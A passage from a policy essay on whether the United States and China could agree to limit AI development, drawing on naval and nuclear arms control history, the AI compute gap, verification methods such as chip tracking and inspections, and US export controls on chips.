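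Japan accepted naval limits partly because the United States had a far larger economy and had started a building programme that Japan could not match. Japan's navy was already taking about a third of the national budget. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, believed that Japan would fall further behind if the race went on. In return for accepting limits, Japan got a promise from the United States and Britain not to add to their fortifications in places such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made a smaller Japanese fleet more effective close to home.

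American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Washington knew that Japan would settle for 60%. Few negotiators have that advantage, and without it the talks might have failed over a difference that both sides could have accepted.

The ratio held for about 14 years, though the navies still competed partly by building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. A 1930 treaty gave Japan better ratios in some smaller ships, but by then many Japanese naval officers regarded any inferior ratio as a humiliation. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed the treaty through. Japan then demanded parity, and in December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

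The commitment problem only partly explains this exit. Japan's ambitions had outgrown the fixed ratio, as the theory would predict, but Japan was not strong enough to win more by racing. Once the United States built in earnest, it gained a much larger advantage than 5:3. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, raise a broader difficulty for the theory. Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will avoid war so that their power can keep growing, yet Germany and Japan were both weak and rising when they went to war.

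The Japanese case suggests that a country can accept second place in AI if it expects to lose the race and gets some compensation, but that the bargain may not survive a change in domestic politics. A Chinese leader who signed a treaty limiting China to 60% of American compute would have to defend that figure at home for as long as the treaty lasted.

### The Soviet Union waits for parity

The Soviet Union refused a freeze on nuclear missiles while it was behind the United States and accepted one after it had caught up. In January 1964, when the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles, President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both countries freeze their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The Soviet government refused and built missiles very quickly for the rest of the decade. The freeze it accepted under SALT in 1972 left it with more silos and submarine launch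 tubes than the United States, although the Americans were ahead in fitting several warheads to each missile.

This is only one case, and other things besides parity changed between 1964 and 1972. American and Soviet satellites had become good enough to count silos. Both governments also feared the cost of a race in missile defences, and Moscow's serious quarrel with China had given it more reason to want better relations with Washington. Parity probably made SALT easier, but nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a freeze at, say, two-thirds of the American level.

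The Soviet Union also signed important agreements while it was behind. In 1963 it agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and in 1968 it signed the NPT. Neither treaty limited how many weapons the Soviet Union could own. Soviet leaders were willing to restrict tests and other countries several years before they would restrict the size of their own arsenal.

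### China's record on nuclear and chemical weapons

China has followed much the same pattern. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 and for years denounced the NPT as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly. When it joined in 1992, the treaty let it keep its weapons, so it gave up little by joining.

China gave up more when it stopped nuclear testing. It carried out its last declared test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. It had tested 45 times, compared with more than 1,000 American tests, so a ban left the United States with far more data for designing and maintaining warheads. This is the best evidence that China will accept a real limit from a position of weakness. The evidence is weaker because China kept testing during the negotiations and apparently stopped only when it had finished the series it wanted. Neither China nor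 the United States has ratified the treaty.

China also ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, which requires it to let international inspectors into some of its chemical plants. Like most states, it gave up little military power by ratifying.

Washington and Beijing disagree about how well China has kept its promises. After China joined the NPT, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Under American pressure over the sale, Beijing promised in 1996 not to help nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. American officials have since accused China of secret nuclear tests and said they cannot certify its compliance with the chemical weapons treaty. Beijing denies breaking either commitment, and no independent body has confirmed a Chinese nuclear test since 1996.

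This record partly supports Dodge and Hochberg, especially on exports, where China's early conduct was poor. But it doesn't show that China signs treaties intending to ignore them. China has refused the limits it disliked most, delayed signing others until it could tolerate the consequences, and then apparently kept the main obligations while leaving marginal questions open to dispute. Negotiators should therefore worry about loopholes and delay at least as much as about outright fraud.

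Beijing has barely discussed limits on its own warheads. It held one round of arms control talks with the Biden administration in November 2023, then suspended further talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

China's nuclear arsenal has grown fast. The Pentagon's 2020 estimate of its warheads was in the low 200s. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* now puts the total at more than 600, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon projects 1,000 by the end of the decade.

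Freezing these numbers would fix China at about an eighth of each rival's stockpile, a much worse ratio than the one Japan eventually rejected. Kang reports that Beijing wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limits. Those cuts would give China a larger relative share. But a government that never meant to accept limits would make the same demand, so the demand alone does not show whether China is bargaining or stalling.

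When China might accept limits also depends on how many warheads it wants. If it adds roughly 100 a year, it would reach the New START limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in the mid-2030s but would not match the total American stockpile until about 2070. China might be ready to discuss limits fairly soon if it mainly wants an arsenal that could survive a first strike, but negotiators could wait decades if it wants full parity, as the Soviet Union did.

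### The end of New START and the Shenzhen declaration

The expiry of New START in February 2026 makes China less likely to sign a nuclear arms control treaty in the short run. Beijing had asked the United States and Russia, which have larger arsenals, to cut first, and now no treaty stops either of them from adding long-range nuclear weapons.

The United States wants China in the next nuclear arms agreement, but three-way bargains are much harder than two-way ones like SALT. If Washington insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Moscow insisted on as many as Washington, no set of numbers could satisfy both unless China had none. A bargain over AI would be simpler in this respect, because no third country is close to the United States and China in AI capability.

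Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first summit of the three countries' leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of what they agreed. The first three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration contains no limits on weapons, no timetable and no provision for monitoring.

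Optimists can point out that the declaration's sentence about nuclear war has an encouraging history. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used it in a joint statement in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits their statement with helping to create the diplomatic conditions for the INF Treaty and START I. But American and Soviet negotiators already had years of practice at arms control by then. China also endorsed the same sentence in January 2022, together with the other four nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and went on expanding its arsenal.

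The promised dialogue would still improve on the silence since 2024. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang, and both would be confidence-building measures. *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also called for adherence to the NPT, which restricts other countries much more than China. His proposals fit a rising power that wants fewer accidents and fewer nuclear states but no limit on its own forces.

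### How far behind China is in AI

Whether the nuclear pattern carries over to AI depends partly on how far behind China is and whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI, a research group, compares models by combining their results on many tests. By its measure, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

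In mid-2026 China seemed to be catching up. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who measured the gap with the US in test performance, found that it fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year.

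By late November the trend appeared to have reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts the likely gap at up to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented American chips and to the outputs of American models. The company Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. On one widely used index, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47. The index's publisher had recently changed its method, so the new tests may explain some of the difference.

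As the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, these figures mostly show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty would care more about how long Chinese models will take to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast and much less certain. The usual figures are also based on release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while before release.

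Estimates of compute differ more widely:

- The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk. This includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.
- 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* applies the same ratio to the two countries as a whole. It also puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's.
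- AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* works with a ratio of only five to one, and expects China to be three to six months behind.

China would have about 6% of the two countries' combined compute on the 16-to-one estimate and about 17% on the five-to-one estimate. Both are far below the Soviet position in 1972. The gap in ability is much smaller, partly because distillation lets China recover roughly half of the lead that American compute should give, according to an Institute for Progress estimate.

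China may not be gaining on the United States in compute. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes China's deficit as "large and growing", while the AI Futures Project expects the gap to stay about the same size if Washington closes loopholes and China makes more chips. China also depends on American chips, which according to 80,000 Hours will provide about two-thirds of its AI computing power by the end of 2027.

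Beijing might also judge its position by how widely AI is adopted. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a Chinese strategy of spreading AI through the whole economy and improving it through use. A government that judged success this way could think it was winning while its best model remained seven months behind. It might then accept a limit on the largest training runs more easily than American officials expect, since those runs would matter less to its plans.

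### Whether being months behind makes agreement likelier

The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in missile launchers before SALT limited them. An AI treaty would probably limit chips or large training runs, and the United States and China are far apart in chips, even though a lag of months in AI looks like near parity. To Beijing, an offer to freeze compute at current levels would look more like Johnson's 1964 proposal than the 1972 SALT agreement.

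China's short lag mainly gives the United States a reason to want an agreement. With a lead of seven months, American companies cannot slow down for long by themselves, as Amodei acknowledges. If they led by five years, they could do so and would hardly need China's consent. The short lag also makes an agreement less attractive to China, because a country that thinks it can catch up next year has little reason to accept second place.

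The weaker country would want a freeze if it expected the gap to grow. Suppose it expected its share in the example to fall to 0.25 instead of rising to 0.5. It would get a total of 0.45 from racing and 0.60 from a freeze. The leader would narrowly agree to the freeze, since it would get 1.40 from freezing and 1.35 from racing. But if the leader expected the weaker country's share to fall to 0.15, it would get 1.45 from racing and would refuse. A freeze therefore suits both countries only while neither expects the balance to move very far.

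Each government can now find evidence that the balance is moving in its favor. A Chinese official can cite the narrow gap of June 2026, and an American official can cite the wider one of November. Fearon describes the same kind of disagreement before Japan attacked Russia in 1904. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. They could not both be right, and Russia refused concessions that might have prevented the war. Better measurements of AI progress that both sides trusted could therefore help negotiators even before anyone proposed a limit.

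The United States may also be reluctant to accept limits. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports that nobody she asked in Washington could say clearly how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. She thinks the fear of losing to China is partly psychological and draws on advantages that matter little at the frontier, such as China's abundant electricity, which does not help much without the chips to use it. If Qian is right, a larger lead might not make Washington more willing to bargain, since it could always find another reason to want more.

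China has to consider whether Washington would keep a promise to let China's share grow. American governments have changed their chip rules repeatedly, and 80,000 Hours reports that Washington approved sales of one powerful Nvidia chip to China in January 2026 after years of tightening. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably doubt that a schedule of increases agreed with one president would last under the next. The two countries could reduce this risk by dividing the bargain into small steps, so that neither gives up much before it sees what the other does.

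Powell cites a later model of Fearon's to explain why small steps can work. In the model, two states bargain over territory that also gives military strength, and they never fight as long as each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. Bargaining can break down if a small concession shifts it sharply, as when a strip of land includes the only mountain pass.

AI might cause a sudden shift in power. If a modest lead allowed one country to fully automate AI research, the lead could become enormous within months, and the loser would have little reason to trust a promise to share the benefits later. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. Most arms control has relied on the threat of answering cheating in kind, which does not help if the cheating has already settled the contest.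 *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies the argument of Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

If progress stays gradual, the theory and the historical cases favour an agreement that lets China's share grow over one that freezes it. Setting the same limit on the size of individual training runs for both countries would come closer to this than limiting total chips, but it would also give away more of the American lead. Negotiators could compensate by starting with a lower ceiling for China that rose on a fixed schedule, though Japan's experience suggests that even a temporary inferior ratio can become a political target.

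Fear can also lead to agreement. Finke notes that the gap between the two countries strongly affects what each would want from a treaty, but that belief in the danger matters too. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war, and governments that held such views accepted inspections they would otherwise have found intolerable. One in three is well above the 20% at which the rising country in the example gives up racing. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to slow down in October 2026, even after several American companies had endorsed some kind of slowdown. Either both governments put the danger much lower than Kennedy did in 1962, or each expects the other to keep racing regardless of what it does.

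## Whether compliance could be checked inside China

Neither China nor the United States will stop racing while it thinks the other may carry on in secret, so an AI agreement needs checks that would work in both countries. The methods researchers have proposed would be fairly good at counting chips and watching known data centres, but much worse at finding hidden ones.

### Why inspection is risky for the country that allows it

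The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of the transparency-security trade-off, in which the access that proves compliance may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies their argument to AI.

Inspection is possible only if the inspected country can safely allow as much access as the inspecting country needs. Otherwise there can be no agreement, even if both governments want one. Missile silos posed little difficulty because a satellite photograph was enough to count them and revealed little else.

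A technology with both civilian and military uses is harder to inspect. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors need close access to tell which it is making, but the owner has reason to limit that access because the factory may contain valuable commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. This conflict is one reason the treaty banning biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system, although Daley adds that ordinary political disputes also contributed.

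Data centres are easy to see, like missile silos, but like fermenters they can serve both civilian and military purposes. The same chips may run a shopping website, a scientific model and an intelligence agency's software. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are running. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its compute in a crisis and which sites do secret work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that even an inspector who only counted chips might learn what security systems protect them.

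AI could help inspectors find a violation in limited data, but it could also help them infer other things from the same data. For example, a series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments. The inspected country also has to worry that its rival could store the data and learn more from it in five years, with better AI systems.

### Looking for data centres from outside

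Satellites are the least intrusive way to look for undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes such a site from a warehouse or factory. Satellites may miss smaller sites, and they cannot show what the chips inside are doing.

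Satellites can reliably find a site only if it is at least about 600 times as large as the smallest clusters that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would make members declare. They could therefore help enforce a rule about the very largest data centres, but not the draft treaty's strict limit.

Power records have similar limits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a government could put the chips in an existing building without changing its power supply much. The computing power that chips deliver per watt is also growing by about 60% a year. At that rate, the same compute would need only about a quarter of the electricity after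 three years.

Small sites matter partly because developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads a large training run across several sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each might do the work of one with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to cheat would willingly pay 30% more to train a model this way.

Public evidence about where the chips are is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located the data centres that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch focused on large sites and used public sources such as building permits, so an intelligence agency could probably find many more. Epoch traced most of the remaining chips to the companies that own them, but it could attribute 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Those chips would fill more than 200 sites of 5,000 chips each, and even if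 nobody has hidden them, inspectors would not know where to look first.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which do little AI work. A search of every large data centre would also include those that run classified government networks, and no government wants to open these to inspectors.

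Chip accounting could begin with a registry much like the one Belfield proposes for his chip club. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up the registry and begin counting in less than a year. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, all of which assume that the major powers want an agreement as badly as the United States wanted to prevent terrorism after September 2001.

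This method would find chips missing from a declared site but not chips that a country never declared, and millions of AI chips already exist that nobody tracked from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that undeclared chips are mainly a problem at the start of an agreement. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, the hidden stock cannot grow and gradually becomes obsolete. A country that planned to cheat would therefore have a strong incentive to hide chips before it signed.

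### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. One approach, called compute accounting, works like an audit:

1. The operator of a data centre declares everything its chips have done.
2. Inspectors rerun random parts of the declared work in a separate data centre that both countries trust, to see whether they get roughly the same results.
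3. They measure how much electricity the chips used, and estimate how much work the chips did in total.
4. They check whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of it.

Small errors matter when a country has many chips. If inspectors could account for 95% of the work done by a million chips, the remaining 5% could hide the output of 50,000 chips running full-time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore think power meters and similar devices are better suited to the early years of an agreement, when a violation still takes a great deal of compute. Their RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes six ways of checking compliance, three based on technology and three on people, each of which could in principle reveal a violation by itself.

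AI chips could keep a signed record of the code and data they used, or report their rough location. These features would give inspectors the most precise information, and a program could check the records and report only whether the site had complied. But the chips would have to be secure against a government that physically holds them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security device, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are much more secure. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion.

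The United States and China would also have to trust each other's chips. American inspectors would have little reason to believe a record signed by a Huawei chip, and Chinese inspectors might think an Nvidia chip contained secret American controls. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in one of its chips, and the company denied installing them. American proposals for chips that report their location had helped create the suspicion.

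Separate monitoring devices avoid some of this distrust because they can be much simpler than AI chips. Some would record a sample of the data that chips exchange, and others would measure power or heat. Both countries could approve the design and take apart randomly chosen devices to look for hidden functions. Inspectors could add some devices to existing data centres, but the best ones for recording data would require changes to the equipment around the chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that a country that helped design such a device might secretly add a way to fake its own compliance.

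Scher and Thiergart also describe a cheaper method that requires no access to anyone's code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions in text, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and watch them with cameras. The method is one of the best answers to the transparency-security trade-off, since it prevents a violation without revealing what the site does. However, it would hamper services that generate images or video, and it might stop working if developers learned to train models with less communication.

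Most of the more advanced methods are not ready. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing chips that can report their location would take two to four years, and secure devices able to enforce a wide range of rules two to five years. Both periods start when a serious effort begins, rather than in 2024. In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the remaining technical problems were receiving little or no work. They identified one set of research grants worth $4.1 million and another expected to be worth $2 million to $10 million.

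### Asking people

People can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. Inspectors could interview engineers, whistleblowers could report violations in return for protection and rewards, and intelligence agencies could recruit sources or intercept messages. These methods could expose a violation at a known data centre or the existence of a secret one. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but they do not know how well any of these methods would work against a small, loyal team.

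Building a frontier model currently takes many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited more than 1,200 to its first Gemini models. A secret project of that size would probably leak. But as AI systems take over more of the work, a government could run such a project with fewer people, and so fewer potential whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues give intelligence a formal role in their draft treaty. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort as well as taking part in the joint one, and each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors. The draft copies this promise from the 1972 treaty on missile defences. International inspectors have often needed help from national intelligence. For example, intelligence from member states helped the IAEA learn about Iran's undeclared enrichment.

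### Research that needs no large facility

Restrictions on AI research would be much harder to verify than restrictions on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

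Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Scher would therefore have inspectors check the training methods used at monitored data centres. A secret team might invent a better method on eight chips, but it could not use that method at a monitored site without inspectors noticing something unfamiliar. The team would then need a large secret data centre, which is easier to find than eight chips.

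This is one of 28 methods in his catalogue. He trusts whistleblowers and intelligence most for secret projects. For known companies, he prefers software that reads their code and alerts inspectors only when it finds something suspicious. An American programme for reporting financial crime offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion.

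Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most people and investors obey the law. That is plausible for companies and academics but not for a secret government programme, where the researchers would be following orders. He considers hidden data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems become good enough to do the research themselves. A government would then need chips but hardly any researchers. If Amodei is right that AI already substantially helps build its successors, that problem is much closer than it was when researchers proposed most of these methods.

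### How many inspections are enough

Inspectors could not visit every data centre all the time. Suppose a country has declared 200 sites, four of which are breaking the rules, and inspectors would certainly notice if they visited any of the four. They choose sites at random and never visit the same one twice.

| Sites visited | Chance of catching a violator if 4 sites cheat | Chance if 1 site cheats |
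|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 10% |
| 50 | 69% | 25% |
| 105 | 95% | 53% |
| 190 | almost 100% | 95% |

If four of 200 declared sites were breaking the rules, inspectors who visited 20 at random and always recognized a violation would have about a 35% chance of catching at least one. They would need to visit more than half of the sites to raise that chance to 95%. If they noticed a violation only half the time, 20 visits would give them about a 19% chance. They could improve their chances by using power data or whistleblower tips to choose suspicious sites, but visits to declared sites would not reveal violations at undeclared ones.

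The number of inspection visits needed depends partly on what a government could gain by cheating and lose if caught. A 35% chance of being caught would deter it only if the penalty were nearly twice the gain from successful cheating. With a 95% chance, a penalty of about a nineteenth of the gain would be enough. A low rate of inspection might therefore be enough for a rule about testing models before release, but not for one that kept either country from gaining a permanent advantage, since hardly any penalty could match that gain.

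In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many on-site inspections a ban on all nuclear tests should allow. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley explains that both numbers were political judgements, not technical calculations, about how much doubt a government could accept and how much spying the inspections might allow. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

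Opponents of a nuclear test ban could always find another reason for doubt. For example, a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how easy it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other evidence. Opponents assumed it would be easy and said any remaining risk was unacceptable, while supporters emphasised the difficulty and the danger of being caught. Both sides made technical arguments, but they could not settle scientifically how much risk to accept.

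Daley expects the same dispute over AI and thinks it could escalate. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Critics of an AI treaty can always describe a small cluster, a distributed training run or a new algorithm that inspectors might miss.

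The history of the test ban is a reason to be cautious about Dodge and Hochberg's claim that AI verification is impossible. They are right if they mean that no system could catch every violation, but the same was true of every arms control treaty. A useful system needs a good enough chance of finding a dangerous violation while the other side still has time to respond. Daley suggests that American and Chinese experts start testing verification methods together before their governments take firm positions. Scientists did this for the later comprehensive test ban, which took two decades.

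### What is harder in China

Since 2023, China's counter-espionage law has covered documents and data related to national security and interests, even if they are not classified as secret. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a hidden data centre would be taking a serious risk unless Beijing changed the law or made an exception. A foreign offer of asylum would do little for someone who could not leave or whose family remained in China. The United States also punishes people who reveal state secrets, but journalists, courts and local planning records make it harder to keep a large building secret there.

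Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and cannot easily resist it, so if Beijing wanted a company to break the rules, they could not be expected to report it. This is a serious problem for any scheme that begins with national regulators reporting on their own companies, as Belfield's chip club does.

Local officials may break the rules even when Beijing wants to comply. They gain from having a successful AI company in their city, just as they gained from the steelworks and power stations that polluted its air. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air quality monitors to improve the readings. The central government made more progress against pollution after it sent its own inspectors to the provinces. A strong central government could therefore make compliance easier to enforce if it wanted compliance, but foreign inspectors would still have to check whether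 it did.

TSMC and Nvidia know roughly how many chips they have sold, but their records do not cover chips made by Chinese companies or show where smuggled chips ended up. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories and their accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They think secret factories for frontier AI chips are not feasible today, so the main difficulty is getting permission to enter. Their analysis deliberately leaves out questions of sovereignty, which may be the hardest in China.

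China has hosted hundreds of routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, at industrial plants and at sites where Japan is destroying weapons that its army abandoned in the Second World War. Those inspectors mostly visit places that China has declared, but the convention also allows inspections at short notice anywhere in a member state, with no right of refusal. No country has ever asked for one, as Scher notes, so nobody knows how China or any other major power would react.

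The test-ban treaty is a weaker precedent. China agreed to host monitoring stations that detect explosions and sample the air, but the first took about two decades to be certified. The treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force. When China signed in 1996, it declared that it opposed the abuse of verification through espionage or human intelligence. It would probably object just as strongly to an AI treaty that relied on foreign intelligence agencies to find hidden data centres, the part of verification that official inspectors do worst.

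China also controls what the IAEA sees. As a recognised nuclear power, it chooses which civilian plants to offer for inspection, and it stopped sending the agency yearly reports on its civilian plutonium after the report for 2016. All this suggests China will accept routine visits to agreed sites but has yet to accept surprise visits to sites that matter to its security.

Beijing may allow foreign inspections when refusing them would hurt China economically. For years, it refused to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. It agreed in 2022, after an American law put the companies at risk of expulsion from American stock exchanges. Audit papers are far less sensitive than a frontier AI laboratory, but the case shows that Beijing can relax its secrecy rules. An AI agreement that offered access to advanced chips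 in return for inspection would give it a similar reason to do so.

### If China inspected the United States

The leading American companies have far more AI compute than the leading Chinese ones, so most of the inspectors' work would be in the United States. Most American discussions assume instead that American inspectors would be checking Chinese data centres. If the greatest danger is that an American company builds something uncontrollable or gives Washington a permanent advantage, the inspections that reassured China would matter most.

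In the extreme case, the United States could let Chinese inspectors confirm that its largest data centres were not being used for a forbidden training run, while China admitted no inspectors. Chinese secrecy, weak regulators and untracked factories would then not hinder inspection.

The difficulty would be persuading Washington. Daley considers a milder bargain, in which each country warns the other about its largest training runs and neither has to stop. He thinks this could appeal to both governments if neither expects a small lead to last. A country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival. It would have even less reason to accept one-way inspection, because it would get no information in return.

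Washington might still agree to inspection if it feared sabotage more. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to sabotage an American project that seems close to superintelligence, and inspection could convince Beijing that there was no such project. China could also offer something else in return for access, perhaps guaranteed supplies of rare earths. But an American government confident of winning and of protecting its data centres would probably refuse.

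The United States also has secrets to protect. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, even though the convention gives no such right. American companies would fear that Chinese inspectors might steal models or training methods, which would help China, as the country that is behind, more than Chinese methods would help the United States.

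Inspectors from third countries might be easier for both governments to accept. Baker and colleagues note that a third party would have less reason to steal secrets, but would lack a great power's intelligence services, and that its inspections might take longer to set up. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The independent evaluators whom Anthropic has promised to admit could also show the United States what an outsider can learn inside a frontier laboratory before anyone has to decide whether to admit a rival's inspectors.

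## Whether supply controls hold against a rival that can make its own

Unlike inspections, export controls on chips don't need China's consent, but they achieve little if China can find another seller, smuggle or rent the chips, or learn to make them.

### What a supplier can withhold

A government that wants to control supply looks for something that the buyer needs but few companies make. It persuades the other countries where those companies are based to adopt the same rules, since otherwise its own exporters lose the sale and the buyer still gets the goods. It then requires exporters to apply for licences, so that it can approve harmless customers and refuse the rest.

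Advanced chips are well suited to supply controls because few companies make the equipment and parts they require. Only ASML makes machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A factory without EUV can use older machines and expose each layer several times. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, did this to make the processor in a Huawei phone in 2023. But every extra exposure takes time and introduces errors, so each wafer yields fewer working chips.

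Supply controls don't suit published model weights at all, because nobody can recall the copies. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of the most capable closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration never enforced it. The rule that replaced it in November 2026 dropped the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

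Chips still matter after a developer has published a model, because running it requires them. A single server with eight advanced chips can run R1 for a small group, while a service for millions of people needs thousands of chips. Chip controls are therefore much better at slowing a large country than at stopping a terrorist cell. If Chinese open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, the gap British government testers found in 2026, such a cell could download a model with most of the abilities of today's best within about half a year.

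### Four years of changing rules

The present American controls began on 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, restricted advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. The original rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data connections and sold China the resulting chip, the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. A year after the original rule, the bureau switched to a test based mainly on calculating speed, and Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20. Japan and the Netherlands also restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023.

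In December 2024 the bureau extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and more equipment. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as "delaying China's development of advanced AI" and impairing its chip industry. A month later, the bureau told chip factories to check more carefully who had designed the chips they were making. TSMC had unknowingly produced AI processors for Huawei, which had ordered them through another company.

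The Trump administration then began to reverse the limits on chip sales to China. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 but allowed them again in July. Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from its AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. Newer Nvidia chips remained banned.

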